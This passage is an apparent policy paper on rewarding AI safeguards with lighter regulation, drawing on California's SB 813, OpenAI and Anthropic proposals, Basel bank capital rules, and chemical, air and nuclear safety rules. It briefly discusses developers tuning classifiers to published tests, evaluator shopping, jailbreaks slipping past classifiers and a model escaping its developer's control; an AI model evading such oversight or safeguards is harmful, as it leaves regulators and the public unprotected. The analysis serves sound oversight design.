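Of these options, faster review seems to burden the public least. If each week on the market is worth 1 unit to the developer, ending a review three weeks sooner provides the whole credit without removing any duties. But this only works where the law makes developers wait for a review, and most of the laws described earlier do not.

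The value of any relief also depends on enforcement, because a company that can safely ignore a duty gains almost nothing from an exemption. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi warns that a federal AI law might go unenforced and that fines of a million dollars would be too small to make large developers comply.

### How California weakened its liability reward

SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, began as an attempt to reward safeguards with protection from lawsuits. When State Senator Jerry McNerney presented the plan in 2025, his office said developers could choose to meet independent safety standards and receive legal protections in return. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the early draft for rewarding "cooperation and early action" instead of relying on litigation.

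Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have given the defendant an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even when the claimant proves the harm. The defence would have covered everything except intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, gives the example of a company that deploys its cars despite noticing serious faults in their certified self-driving system. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

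The committee argued that developers with such protection would have little economic reason to look for new risks after certification. Suppose the developer in the example above expects to pay 20 units in damages over the model's life. A nearly complete defence is worth close to 20 units, far more than the 3 needed to get the safeguard built, and it removes most of the financial incentive to take other precautions.

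At the hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, unless the claimant produced evidence to the contrary. The presumption covered only developers, so the company running the cars would have lost its protection. The committee's objection is weaker against this version, because a negligent developer could still lose. But an injured person rarely has access to a developer's internal records, and a presumption makes that disadvantage worse.

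A committee held the bill on 23 May 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025). By January 2026 it no longer contained the liability clause. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission and a system of certifiers, and quotes a complaint from TechNet, an industry group, that the bill "lacks clear incentives". TechNet had also opposed the 2025 version, which offered a very large incentive, so its support evidently depended on more than the reward.

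The final wording of SB 813 came from amendments in a 1 July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 813*, 2026). The enacted text (reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026) applies to lawsuits alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system or model caused harm. In those lawsuits, the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

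The clause makes the existence of an audit relevant, whatever the auditor found. A developer could use a clean audit to show that it took care, and a claimant could use a critical one to show that the developer ignored a warning. A law firm writing on Mondaq called the clause's exact meaning unclear but suggested that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Courts could probably have done so before the clause. In 2025 the Consumer Attorneys of California told the Senate committee that courts can consider whether a company followed industry standards when deciding whether it acted reasonably.

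This is a much smaller reward than the original defence offered. An audit that lowered the developer's expected damages by a tenth would be worth 2 units, too little to justify a safeguard that needs a credit of 3.

The enacted law also omits the July draft's "advanced safety standard", which recognised systems that substantially exceed legal requirements. Covered audits are voluntary and examine the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 therefore gives developers a modest reason to document their compliance, but very little reason to build safeguards the law does not require.

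### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

The two companies would benefit from liability protection, yet both have published proposals opposing a general version of it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated 2 June for a federal law, calls for liability rules that keep developers accountable for severe harms and do not provide "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. OpenAI rejects only "blanket" safe harbours, so it could still support a narrower protection, such as a presumption of care for a particular safeguard. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI offers a single principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard.

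In OpenAI's plan, safeguards matter mainly at release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before public release, examining their abilities, their safeguards and the risk of the system as deployed. CAISI could recommend further mitigations but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A developer with good safeguards would therefore get a better published evaluation but would not be exempt from evaluation.

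OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and it wants evaluators to assess those systems with their safeguards in place. Agencies could then reward safeguards with government contracts, without reducing any of developers' legal duties.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), also from June, recommends more specifically that compliance with a federal law should not in itself bring "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. That would rule out both of SB 813's earlier forms of protection, but probably not the final clause, which creates no presumption.

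Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. Safeguards do not affect whether a developer is covered, but they do affect some of its duties. A developer would have to publish a system card for a general release if the model was materially more capable than its earlier models, or if it was comparable to them but had materially weaker safeguards. A developer that kept its safeguards strong could therefore avoid publishing some system cards while still being covered by the law.

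Anthropic has since turned these ideas into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If courts judged that risk with safeguards in place, a strong safeguard could keep a model on the market, which would help the developer far more than filing fewer reports.

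### Evidence from factories and workplaces

US regulators have offered employers similar bargains. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs the Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise worksites with strong safety systems and spare them routine inspections. From 2000 to 2009, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran Performance Track, a similar scheme for facilities with good environmental records. Coglianese and Nash's *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition* treats both as attempts to encourage companies to regulate themselves by recognising them publicly. Recognition adds to a company's private benefit, so the regulator can offer less credit. If it raised the private benefit in the example from 1 to 2, a credit of 2 would be enough.

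The EPA's Performance Track program lightened members' obligations without changing their legal class. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that members remained subject to the same legal requirements as other facilities, although the EPA and the states reduced some routine reporting. The EPA reported that one hazardous waste rule let eligible members inspect their own sites monthly instead of daily or weekly. Members had to reapply every three years, and the agency regularly reviewed their compliance records in between, according to EPA's *Performance Track*. A three-year renewal period would be far too long for AI safeguards that are as easy to change as a classifier.

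To join, a facility needed an independently assessed environmental management system and a record of sustained compliance. It also had to commit to measurable improvements beyond the law. These entry rules make the results hard to interpret. Members might average one violation every ten years while other facilities average three, but if the members already averaged one before they joined, the programme prevented no violations. OSHA's scheme has the same problem because it admits worksites partly for their low injury rates.

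A before-and-after comparison removes the effect of fixed differences between members and non-members, but it counts any improvement that was already happening as an effect of the programme. Evaluators could also compare members with unsuccessful applicants, who were also interested in joining. Performance Track accepted 87 of 117 applicants in one of its busiest recruiting years, so there may have been a small group of unsuccessful applicants to study. Offering places by lottery to qualified applicants would give the most convincing answer.

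The official assessments were lukewarm. The EPA Office of Inspector General's main criticism is the title of its 2007 report, *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value*. RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* found "mixed success" in the programme's concepts, design and implementation. RAND's findings can help a legislature design a reward scheme, but they do not measure how much pollution members avoided because of the rewards. Similar state programmes collected plenty of information from their members, but little of it was useful for evaluation.

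A safeguard credit for AI would be even harder to evaluate, because only about five companies develop frontier models in the United States, and assigning the credit by lottery among so few would prove little. A regulator could at least test each developer's safeguards before announcing the credit and again afterwards. Without the first test, the regulator could not tell whether the credit had encouraged a safeguard or the safeguard already existed.

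### Gaming the demonstration

If developers can earn lighter obligations by demonstrating safeguards, they have a reason to improve their test results, most simply by tuning the safeguards to the test. A developer might train its classifier on published test questions until it blocks 98 of 100 of them but only 80 of 100 new requests of the same kind. Testers can respond by keeping their questions secret and attacking the public service without notice, from ordinary accounts. Any reduction in obligations should then depend on the unannounced result. The regulator could also see from the gap between the two scores how far the developer had tuned its safeguard to the published test.

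Developers may also look for a lenient auditor, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a weak safeguard, and their errors are independent. A developer that quietly consults five auditors and submits only the best report has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting a weak safeguard approved. If the regulator assigns one auditor at random, the chance stays at 20%. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to high-stakes cases. A cheaper rule would require developers to disclose every audit they commission, including those they abandon.

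Random assignment needs enough competent auditors. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, told the Senate committee in 2025 that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers. The committee feared that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards.

Payment creates a similar pressure even when the developer cannot choose its auditor. SB 813 lets a state-recognised auditor accept market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. AB 1405, a companion law, bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. These rules prevent a developer from buying a good result outright, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic proposes government funding or a common industry fund, which would remove much of that pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology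 points out that, with so few frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private market.

A developer can also pass every test honestly with a safeguard that leaves the main risk untouched. The classifier in the earlier example removed 95% of public misuse but only 57% of the model's total risk. An independent auditor who tested it without notice would confirm the 95%, and the developer could still use that figure to argue for lighter obligations in general. Better auditing would not prevent this, so the regulator has to lighten only the duties that address the same risk as the safeguard.

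Another reply is to reward outcomes instead of safeguards, so that a developer gains nothing from a control that doesn't reduce harm. This works for frequent harms such as workplace injuries, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. If a model with no safeguards has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, an average of 99 out of 100 such models will finish the year without causing one. Counting smaller incidents gives more data, but it favours developers that don't look for them. The most practical option is probably for the regulator to recruit skilled attackers, then reward developers according to how rarely the attacks succeed and how quickly the developers fix the weaknesses found.

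If the developer pays 1 unit for these checks, the credit in the original example must rise from 3 to 4. Requiring fewer routine reports may then be too small a reward to change what a developer builds, while a lower designation or protection from lawsuits would be large enough to make gaming worthwhile. Public or pooled funding for the checks would keep the necessary credit at 3 and let regulators use smaller rewards, which do less damage if a safeguard turns out to be weak.

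## How bank regulation credits measures that reduce risk

Bank regulators have long given limited credit for measures that reduce risk. A bank that takes collateral for a loan may hold less capital against that loan. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators also keep a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and a bank cannot leave that list by showing it is unlikely to fail. Both sets of rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards take legal effect only when countries adopt them.

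### How collateral lowers a capital requirement

A bank's minimum capital for a loan is 8% of the exposure (the amount at stake) multiplied by a risk weight, which is higher for riskier borrowers. A loan of 100 to a company with a risk weight of 100% needs capital of 8. If the borrower pledges assets that the bank can sell after a default, the "comprehensive approach" in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* lets the bank reduce the exposure. The formula has kept the same form since the Basel Committee used it in Basel II, the previous generation of its rules:

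E* = max(0, E × (1 + He) − C × (1 − Hc − Hfx)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- E* is the exposure after counting the collateral, and E is the exposure before it;
- C is the current value of the collateral;
- He is a haircut, or percentage adjustment, in case whatever the bank lent rises in value;
- Hc is a haircut in case the collateral loses value before the bank can sell it;
- Hfx is a further haircut of 8% if the loan and the collateral are in different currencies.

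Suppose a bank lends 100 in cash against shares worth 80 in the same currency. The haircuts for the cash (He) and for currency mismatch (Hfx) are both zero. Shares from a main stock index have a 20% haircut, so the bank counts 64 of the 80 and its exposure falls from 100 to 36. At a 100% risk weight, the capital it needs falls from 8 to 2.88.

The 20% haircut has applied in this form since January 2023, and the Basel Committee keeps it in the version due to take effect in November 2028. It assumes the bank revalues the shares daily, can demand more collateral if they fall, and needs ten business days to close out the loan. Ordinary secured loans usually give the bank no right to demand more collateral, so for those loans the assumed period is twenty days. The haircut increases with the square root of that period, and increases further if the bank revalues the shares less often than daily.

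| Loan of 100 against shares worth 80 | Haircut | Exposure | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-index shares, daily revaluation and calls for more collateral | 20% | 36 | 2.88 |
| Other listed shares, on the same terms | 30% | 44 | 3.52 |
| Ordinary secured loan, main-index shares, revalued daily | 28.3% | 42.6 | 3.41 |
| Ordinary secured loan, main-index shares, revalued every 20 business days | 39.5% | 51.6 | 4.13 |
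| Shares in the borrower itself | No credit | 100 | 8 |

Under the 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, a bank could estimate haircuts from its own data with its supervisor's approval. Under the 2023 version, banks must use the standard figures, even though share prices are public and a supervisor could easily check a bank's estimate.

### Conditions for the credit

The bank gets this relief only if the collateral is likely to work when the borrower defaults. The loan documents must bind all parties and be enforceable in every relevant jurisdiction, and the bank must repeat its legal review as often as needed to be sure this remains true. It also needs procedures for selling the collateral promptly.

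Collateral must not tend to lose value for the same reason the borrower defaults. A bank gets no credit for holding the borrower's own shares, because they would probably be nearly worthless when the bank needed to sell them. The Basel Committee requires that there be no "material positive correlation" between the borrower's credit quality and the collateral's value.

Protection that ends before the loan does earns only partial credit. It must originally have run for at least a year and have at least three months left. The bank then counts

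Pa = P × (t − 0.25) / (T − 0.25),

where P is the value of the protection after haircuts, t is the number of years it has left, and T is the number of years left on the loan, up to a maximum of five. If the pledge in the example had one year left and the loan had three, the 64 units of discounted collateral would count as only 17.5. The bank would need capital of 6.6.

A guarantee from a third party can also earn credit, but not if the guarantor can cancel it unilaterally. A bank may not count the same protection twice, for instance by claiming credit for a guarantee that the loan's risk weight already reflects.

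### Caps and backstops

Banks could once reduce their capital requirement for operational losses, such as those from fraud or a computer failure, by insuring against them. Under Basel II's advanced measurement approach, banks estimated the requirement with their own models and could deduct the value of their insurance, up to 20% of the total. A bank with a requirement of 50 and insurance that its model valued at 20 could deduct only 10.

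The Basel Committee has since withdrawn the advanced approach, and countries are adopting its replacement on their own timetables. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed doing so in *Implementation of the Basel 3.1 standards* (2022). The replacement has no separate deduction for insurance. In countries where a bank's past losses affect the new charge, the bank can subtract an insurance payment from a loss only after the insurer has paid.

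Another limit, the output floor, applies to banks that calculate risk weights with their own models. Their total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. If the standard formulas gave 100 and a bank's model gave 50, the bank would have to use 72.5 and hold capital of 5.8 instead of 4.

The leverage ratio ignores risk weights. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, a paper on the Bank for International Settlements website, calls it a backstop to the risk-based rules. A bank's highest-quality capital must be at least 3% of its total exposure, and collateral generally does not reduce that total. If a bank made only loans like the one in the example, the collateral formula would require 2.88 for each loan and the leverage ratio would require 3. Better collateral would then not lower the bank's capital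 requirement any further, and the leverage ratio would limit the damage from an error in the haircut.

### Why a safe bank stays on the list

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains how supervisors choose the banks that need extra capital because of their importance to the world economy. Supervisors measure the impact of a bank's failure, "rather than the likelihood that a failure could occur". They score each bank in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, connections with other financial institutions, complexity, and how hard its services would be to replace.

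A bank's score for global systemic importance is roughly its share of the activity of a large sample of banks, multiplied by 10,000. A bank with 2% of the total in every category scores 200. The cutoff for designation is 130, and banks above it fall into buckets 100 points wide, with a larger capital surcharge in each higher bucket. None of the categories measures how well the bank manages its risks. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2023), a version of the rules that takes effect on 1 January 2027, still uses this kind of score.

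The surcharge is meant to make these banks less likely to fail, so taking a bank off the list for being safe would create the circularity described earlier.

Supervisors may override a score in exceptional cases, but they may not do so because a bank seems unlikely to fail or because its country is well prepared to wind up failed banks. Preparation can still affect a bank's obligations. The Basel Committee suggests that supervisors could impose an even higher surcharge on a designated bank that lacks a credible plan for its own recovery or closure.

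European banks get one concession within the class. Euro-area countries share arrangements for supervising banks and dealing with their failure, which should make a cross-border failure easier to manage. The Basel Committee (2022) agreed to recognise 66% of the fall in score these banks would get if their business within the area counted as domestic. According to ECB Banking Supervision, this can move a bank down by one bucket at most and cannot remove it from the list.

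Suppose treating this business as domestic would lower a bank's score from 240 to 180. The bank gets credit for about 40 of the 60 points, so its adjusted score is 200 and it moves from the second bucket to the first. A bank whose score would fall from 140 to 110 gets an adjusted score of 120. It remains designated even though 120 is below the cutoff.

A bank can get off the list by becoming smaller, simpler or less connected, because its failure would then do less damage. When a bank's score falls into a lower bucket, the Basel Committee lets it drop the higher surcharge immediately, although national authorities may make it wait.

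### MetLife v. FSOC

American regulators have been less consistent about companies other than banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can place a company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability. The Act lists factors for FSOC to consider, including the company's debts and how much other agencies already regulate it, but does not specify whether FSOC must estimate how likely the distress is.

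In December 2014 FSOC designated the insurer MetLife by nine votes to one. It assumed that MetLife was in distress and examined how the damage might spread. MetLife sued, and Judge Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, rescinded the designation for three reasons:

1. FSOC's 2012 guidance treated high debt, unstable funding and light regulation as signs that a company was vulnerable to distress. In MetLife's case, FSOC used these factors only to assess the effects of distress, and denied that it had changed its approach.
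2. The guidance required a threat serious enough to do significant damage to the broader economy. FSOC added up other companies' exposures to MetLife without estimating what they would lose.
3. FSOC refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

The court ruled against FSOC on likelihood because FSOC had neither followed its own guidance nor explained why not. The ruling did not establish that Dodd-Frank requires a test of likelihood. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, so no higher court decided the question.

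MetLife also wanted FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from other companies' exposures. FSOC accepted that collateral protects a lender from direct losses, but argued that if many lenders sold it at once, falling prices would hurt other holders of similar assets. Collyer objected that FSOC had not quantified either effect. FSOC's argument is still plausible, and it gives a reason to treat collateral differently in the two kinds of decision, because a pledge of shares can make one loan much safer while doing little to protect the financial system.

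### Should likelihood count?

The Constitutional Accountability Center, which supported FSOC in the appeal, argued in a 2017 brief that FSOC was right to ask whether distress at MetLife could threaten the country, rather than how likely that distress was. FSOC had told MetLife that a likelihood test would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew complained that the court had added requirements Congress never enacted, according to Shearman & Sterling's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council Files Appeal to Metlife Decision* (2016).

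The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* objects that FSOC never considered how likely MetLife was to fall into distress. The benefit of designating a company depends on that likelihood. Suppose a company's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would halve the chance of collapse at a cost of $1 billion a year. If the chance of collapse is 1 in 50 each year, designation prevents $5 billion of expected damage a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it prevents only $0.25 billion, which is less than it costs.

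The calculation is right, but it helps only if regulators can tell the two companies apart in advance. The insurer AIG had credit ratings in the AA range until 15 September 2008, the day before the government rescued it. Regulators relying on those ratings would have classed AIG as safe. A regulator can estimate the size of a collapse more reliably than its likelihood, because a company's debts and connections are visible before it fails.

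FSOC has adopted each position in turn. Its 2019 guidance required it to assess the likelihood of distress and weigh costs against benefits before designating a company. FSOC (2023) replaced that guidance and dropped both steps, according to Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023). On 25 March 2026, FSOC voted unanimously to propose another change (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The proposal would restore both steps and start with risky activities across the market, according to Orrick. FSOC would keep the power to designate single companies as a backstop (Debevoise, *Back to the Future*, 2026). In July, the *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) by CIGFO, a council of inspectors general who oversee financial regulators, still described the changes as proposals.

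The 2026 proposal would also give a company time to fix its risks, generally 180 days, according to FindKnowDo's *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. This is the closest American equivalent to letting safeguards prevent a designation. It suits changes that are hard to undo, such as selling off businesses. FSOC designated GE Capital in 2013 and removed the designation in 2016, after the company had sold much of its business. A company that only tightened its internal controls could loosen them once FSOC stopped watching closely, and FSOC would have to notice and reopen the case.

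### What an AI regulator could borrow

An AI regulator could copy the main division in the Basel rules by crediting safeguards when it sets obligations but not when it designates models. It could also set its own haircut on a developer's test results and raise it as the latest independent test gets older. In the earlier example, a classifier removes 57 of a model's 100 units of risk. With a 20% haircut, the regulator would recognise a reduction of 45.6 units, so the remaining risk would count as 54.4 instead of 43.

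Under the rule against correlated protection, a developer would get no extra credit for a second classifier that misses the same attacks as the first. The rule on guarantees would be harder to satisfy, because a developer can switch off its own classifier at any time. To get credit under a similar rule, the developer would have to give up the right to weaken the classifier without the regulator's consent. Some duties, such as reporting incidents and securing the weights, could work like the leverage ratio and apply in full however good the safeguards were.

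Regulators cannot apply the same haircuts to AI safeguards. Bank supervisors can use decades of daily share prices to estimate how far shares might fall in ten days. Classifiers have no market price, and a good record against known attacks is weak evidence that they will stop a jailbreak nobody has invented yet. A bank also learns immediately when its collateral loses value, whereas a developer may not know that someone has found a way past its classifier.

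Banks also have better records of losses than AI developers do. The Basel Committee has detailed rules for the operational loss data that banks must keep, including a deadline for recording legal losses. AI developers can record jailbreaks and smaller incidents, but they have no comparable history of catastrophes from which to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the worst risks.

A bank can also absorb mistakes more easily than an AI developer can. If the haircut on one loan is too small, the bank can cover the loss from capital it holds against thousands of loans. An AI developer may have only one or two frontier models, and no amount of capital would reverse a mass-casualty attack. A regulator that applied the collateral formula to AI models would have to set the haircuts by judgement, and would have good reason to start well above 20%.

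## How chemical and nuclear safety rules credit protective measures

Like AI regulators, chemical and nuclear regulators worry most about accidents too rare to provide good statistics. They often decide whether to credit a protective measure based on whether it would still work during the accident. Air pollution regulators deal with daily, measurable harm and are more willing to let a protective measure move a plant into a less strictly regulated class.

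### Chemical plants and the worst case

The US Risk Management Program covers industrial processes that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance. The regulations, in eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* as they stood in June 2026, sort these processes into three levels. A process qualifies for Program 1, the lightest, if it meets three conditions:

1. In the past five years it has had no accident that killed or injured anyone off the site or required environmental restoration there.
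2. In a worst-case release, dangerous levels of gas, heat or blast would not reach any place open to the public, such as a house or a park.
3. The operator has coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders.

Program 3 covers most other processes in industries with poor accident records, such as oil refining, and those already under OSHA's standard for hazardous processes. Program 2 covers the rest. Operators in Programs 2 and 3 must train workers, maintain equipment, audit their own compliance and investigate incidents. An operator in Program 1 mainly has to submit its worst-case analysis and accident history, and certify that no further measures are needed to protect people off-site.

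For the worst case, the operator assumes that the vessel holding the most of the substance fails in hot weather, with very little wind to disperse the vapour. The operator also assumes that a toxic gas escapes within ten minutes, and that a toxic liquid spills at once and spreads into a pool one centimetre deep unless something contains it. The pool from a 10-cubic-metre tank would cover 1,000 square metres. A dike (a low wall around the tank) enclosing 100 square metres would limit the pool to a tenth of that area, so vapour would enter the air at roughly a tenth of the rate and remain dangerous over a shorter distance. If dangerous vapour no longer reached the nearest house, the process could move into Program 1.

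The chemical rules let a safeguard lower a designation only if the safeguard is passive, meaning it works "without human, mechanical, or other energy input". EPA's *What measures qualify as "passive mitigation"?* classifies dikes, containment walls and building enclosures as passive, while sprinklers, valves and flares are active. A passive measure must also withstand the event that causes the release, so an operator gets no credit for a wall that the explosion would knock down.

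EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* discusses a wastewater plant with a scrubber designed to keep escaped chlorine from reaching dangerous levels off the site. The operator must leave the scrubber out of the worst case, however good it is. The operator may include it in an "alternative scenario", a less severe accident that operators in Programs 2 and 3 must also analyse, provided the scrubber would survive the accident and still function. Alternative scenarios help communities and emergency services prepare but do not affect a plant's Program level.

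### Why EPA excluded active equipment

Some companies wanted the worst-case scenario to give credit for active equipment that had backups. EPA refused in its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996) because explosions had destroyed the pipes that supply water for fighting fires, and a blast that destroys a pump can also destroy its backup. Other commenters wanted no credit for passive measures either, but EPA thought it unrealistic to assume that structures built to withstand a catastrophe would fail during one.

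EPA also considered setting each plant's level by the likelihood of an accident there. That would have required data on the plant's equipment, maintenance, operators and safety systems, and EPA found that such data "rarely exist". Using manufacturers' failure rates would have introduced errors of unknown size, and a defensible analysis could cost more than complying with the rule. Delaware had tried a simple risk-based scheme for fewer than 100 sites, but smaller companies had to ask state officials which rules applied to them. The state advised EPA against a national version, which the agency expected would have to cover 66,000 sites.

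A regulator might oversee only 5 to 15 AI companies and could examine each one closely, so the objection about cost is much weaker for AI. The objection about data is stronger, because opponents study classifiers for weaknesses, which doesn't happen with valves.

An operator with a written rule to keep a tank half full may assume in its worst-case analysis that the tank is half full when it fails. This safeguard depends entirely on people, and critics objected that staff might ignore the rule. EPA accepted such limits because they had been reliable at many sites and because the credit would encourage operators to store less. An operator that exceeds its own limit without first updating the analysis violates the regulations.

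A measure can also make the substance itself less dangerous. One refinery mixes its hydrofluoric acid with an additive that, in tests, greatly reduced the fine droplets that carry the acid long distances. EPA's *Acid aerosol reducing additive as passive mitigation* concludes that the additive is not passive mitigation, because it does not contain a release. The refinery can instead account for the additive when it describes what would escape in its release scenarios, including the worst case.

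The chemical rules have no safety margin between Program 1 and Program 2. EPA's *Assigning program level 1 if a public receptors is just beyond distance* considers a process whose worst-case release reaches 0.3 miles when the nearest public place is 0.32 miles away. Under the wording of the regulations, that difference of about 32 metres is enough to meet the distance condition for Program 1, because the assumptions about weather and spill size are already cautious. Operators must review the analysis at least every five years, and within six months of any change likely to double or halve the distance. If a process stops meeting the conditions for Program 1, the operator must meet the requirements of the stricter level.

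EPA proposed changes to the programme in February 2026, which National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) counts as the fourth attempt in ten years. The proposal mainly targets duties that EPA added in 2024 and does not seem to focus on the 1996 rules on passive and active measures. One of the 2024 duties requires some refineries and chemical plants to adopt at least one practicable passive measure or a similarly protective combination of active and procedural ones. Active equipment can therefore help a company meet an obligation even though it cannot lower the plant's level. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal in August, and Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* reported that EPA expected to finish in late 2026.

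### Air pollution limits that change a plant's class

Under the Clean Air Act, a plant is a "major source" of hazardous air pollutants if it emits, or has the potential to emit, at least 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons of all of them combined. Major sources must meet strict standards, which EPA bases on the best-performing plants in each industry. Smaller plants, called "area sources", have lighter federal standards or none.

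A plant's potential to emit is the most it could release in a year of running at full capacity, "considering controls". Suppose a factory would release 24 tons of one solvent if it ran all 8,760 hours of the year. If its owner accepts a permit limiting it to 3,000 hours, the factory's potential to emit falls to 8.2 tons and it becomes an area source. A filter can have the same effect if the permit requires it. Unlike the chemical accident rules, the Clean Air Act lets active equipment lower a plant's designation.

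The dispute has been about which limits count. In 1994 EPA decided to count a control only if it was federally enforceable, which excluded many state and local limits. Industry groups sued, and in National Mining Association v. EPA (1995) a federal appeals court held that EPA could require controls to be effective but had not justified ignoring state and local controls that worked. EPA's 1996 interim policy also accepted limits that a state or local agency could enforce in law and in practice, and in 2020 EPA removed the word "federally" from its definition.

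The words "in practice" exclude some limits that look strict. In United States v. Louisiana-Pacific (1987), a federal court in Colorado refused to count a blanket cap on a factory's annual emissions because inspectors could hardly verify it. Limits on operating hours or on the amount of material processed did count, because inspectors could check them against the factory's records. An AI regulator would similarly struggle to verify a developer's promise to keep residual risk below some number, but it could check a promise to serve no more than 50 named organisations.

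### "Once in, always in"

In May 1995, EPA announced that a plant could avoid a major-source standard only by becoming an area source before its first deadline for complying with that standard. Otherwise, it would stay under the standard permanently, a policy that became known as "once in, always in". EPA wanted to stop plants from escaping a standard by making the pollution cuts it required.

Suppose a plant would emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year without controls, but a standard requires a 95% cut. It now emits 5 tons, which is below the class's threshold of 10. If the owner could leave the class by accepting a limit of 9.9 tons, it could run its filters less and nearly double its emissions. This is the circularity argument applied to physical filters, except that the new limit is enforceable, so emissions could not lawfully return to 100 tons.

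EPA withdrew the policy in January 2018, arguing that the Act sets no deadline for becoming an area source. A federal appeals court dismissed a challenge in 2019 without ruling on that argument, because it found that the withdrawal memo was not a final action and so could not be challenged. EPA's 2020 rule then let plants reclassify at any time. In September 2024 the agency partly reversed itself by requiring plants under certain standards for seven persistent pollutants, including mercury, to keep meeting those standards even after reclassifying. Congress overturned the 2024 rule by a resolution that President Trump signed in June 2025, which left the 2020 rule in force for all pollutants. EPA cannot reissue the 2024 rule in substantially the same form without a new law.

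There is little good evidence on whether plants polluted more after they were reclassified. For the 2020 rule, EPA looked at the permits of several dozen plants that had reclassified since the withdrawal, and reported that nearly all were keeping the controls or practices they had used to meet the stricter standards. This is mildly reassuring, but permits only show what plants are allowed to do, and the owners had had less than three years to make changes. The first plants to reclassify may also have had the least reason to emit more. Opponents' forecasts of large increases could overstate the effect, because they were mostly calculated from what plants would be allowed to emit. Nobody has shown that large increases were common, but the rule still allows them up to the threshold.

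### Nuclear sites and the unmitigated release

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns nuclear laboratories and weapons plants, categorises its facilities with a standard called DOE-STD-1027. Category 1 is for facilities where an unmitigated release could have significant consequences beyond the site. In category 2 the significant consequences would stay on the site, and in category 3 they would stay close to the release. Analysts start by dividing the quantity of each radioactive material by its threshold for a category and adding the results:

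Q₁/T₁ + Q₂/T₂ + … ≥ 1.

A building with 60% of the threshold for one material and 50% for another has a combined score of 1.1, so it reaches the category even though neither material would be enough alone.

Analysts estimating an "unmitigated" release need not assume that everything escapes. They may consider the material's form and location, how easily it disperses and what energy is available to spread it. Plutonium in a solid block, for instance, is harder to inhale than the same amount as powder. Analysts cannot count ventilation or fire suppression. A site can leave out material in certified shipping containers built to survive severe accidents, but only while the certificates are current.

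DOE requires a detailed safety analysis for facilities in all three categories. In this analysis, the operator gets credit for ventilation and fire suppression by showing which accidents each system would prevent or limit. DOE approves the analysis before work goes ahead, so a good sprinkler system can help a facility get permission to operate, but it doesn't change the facility's category.

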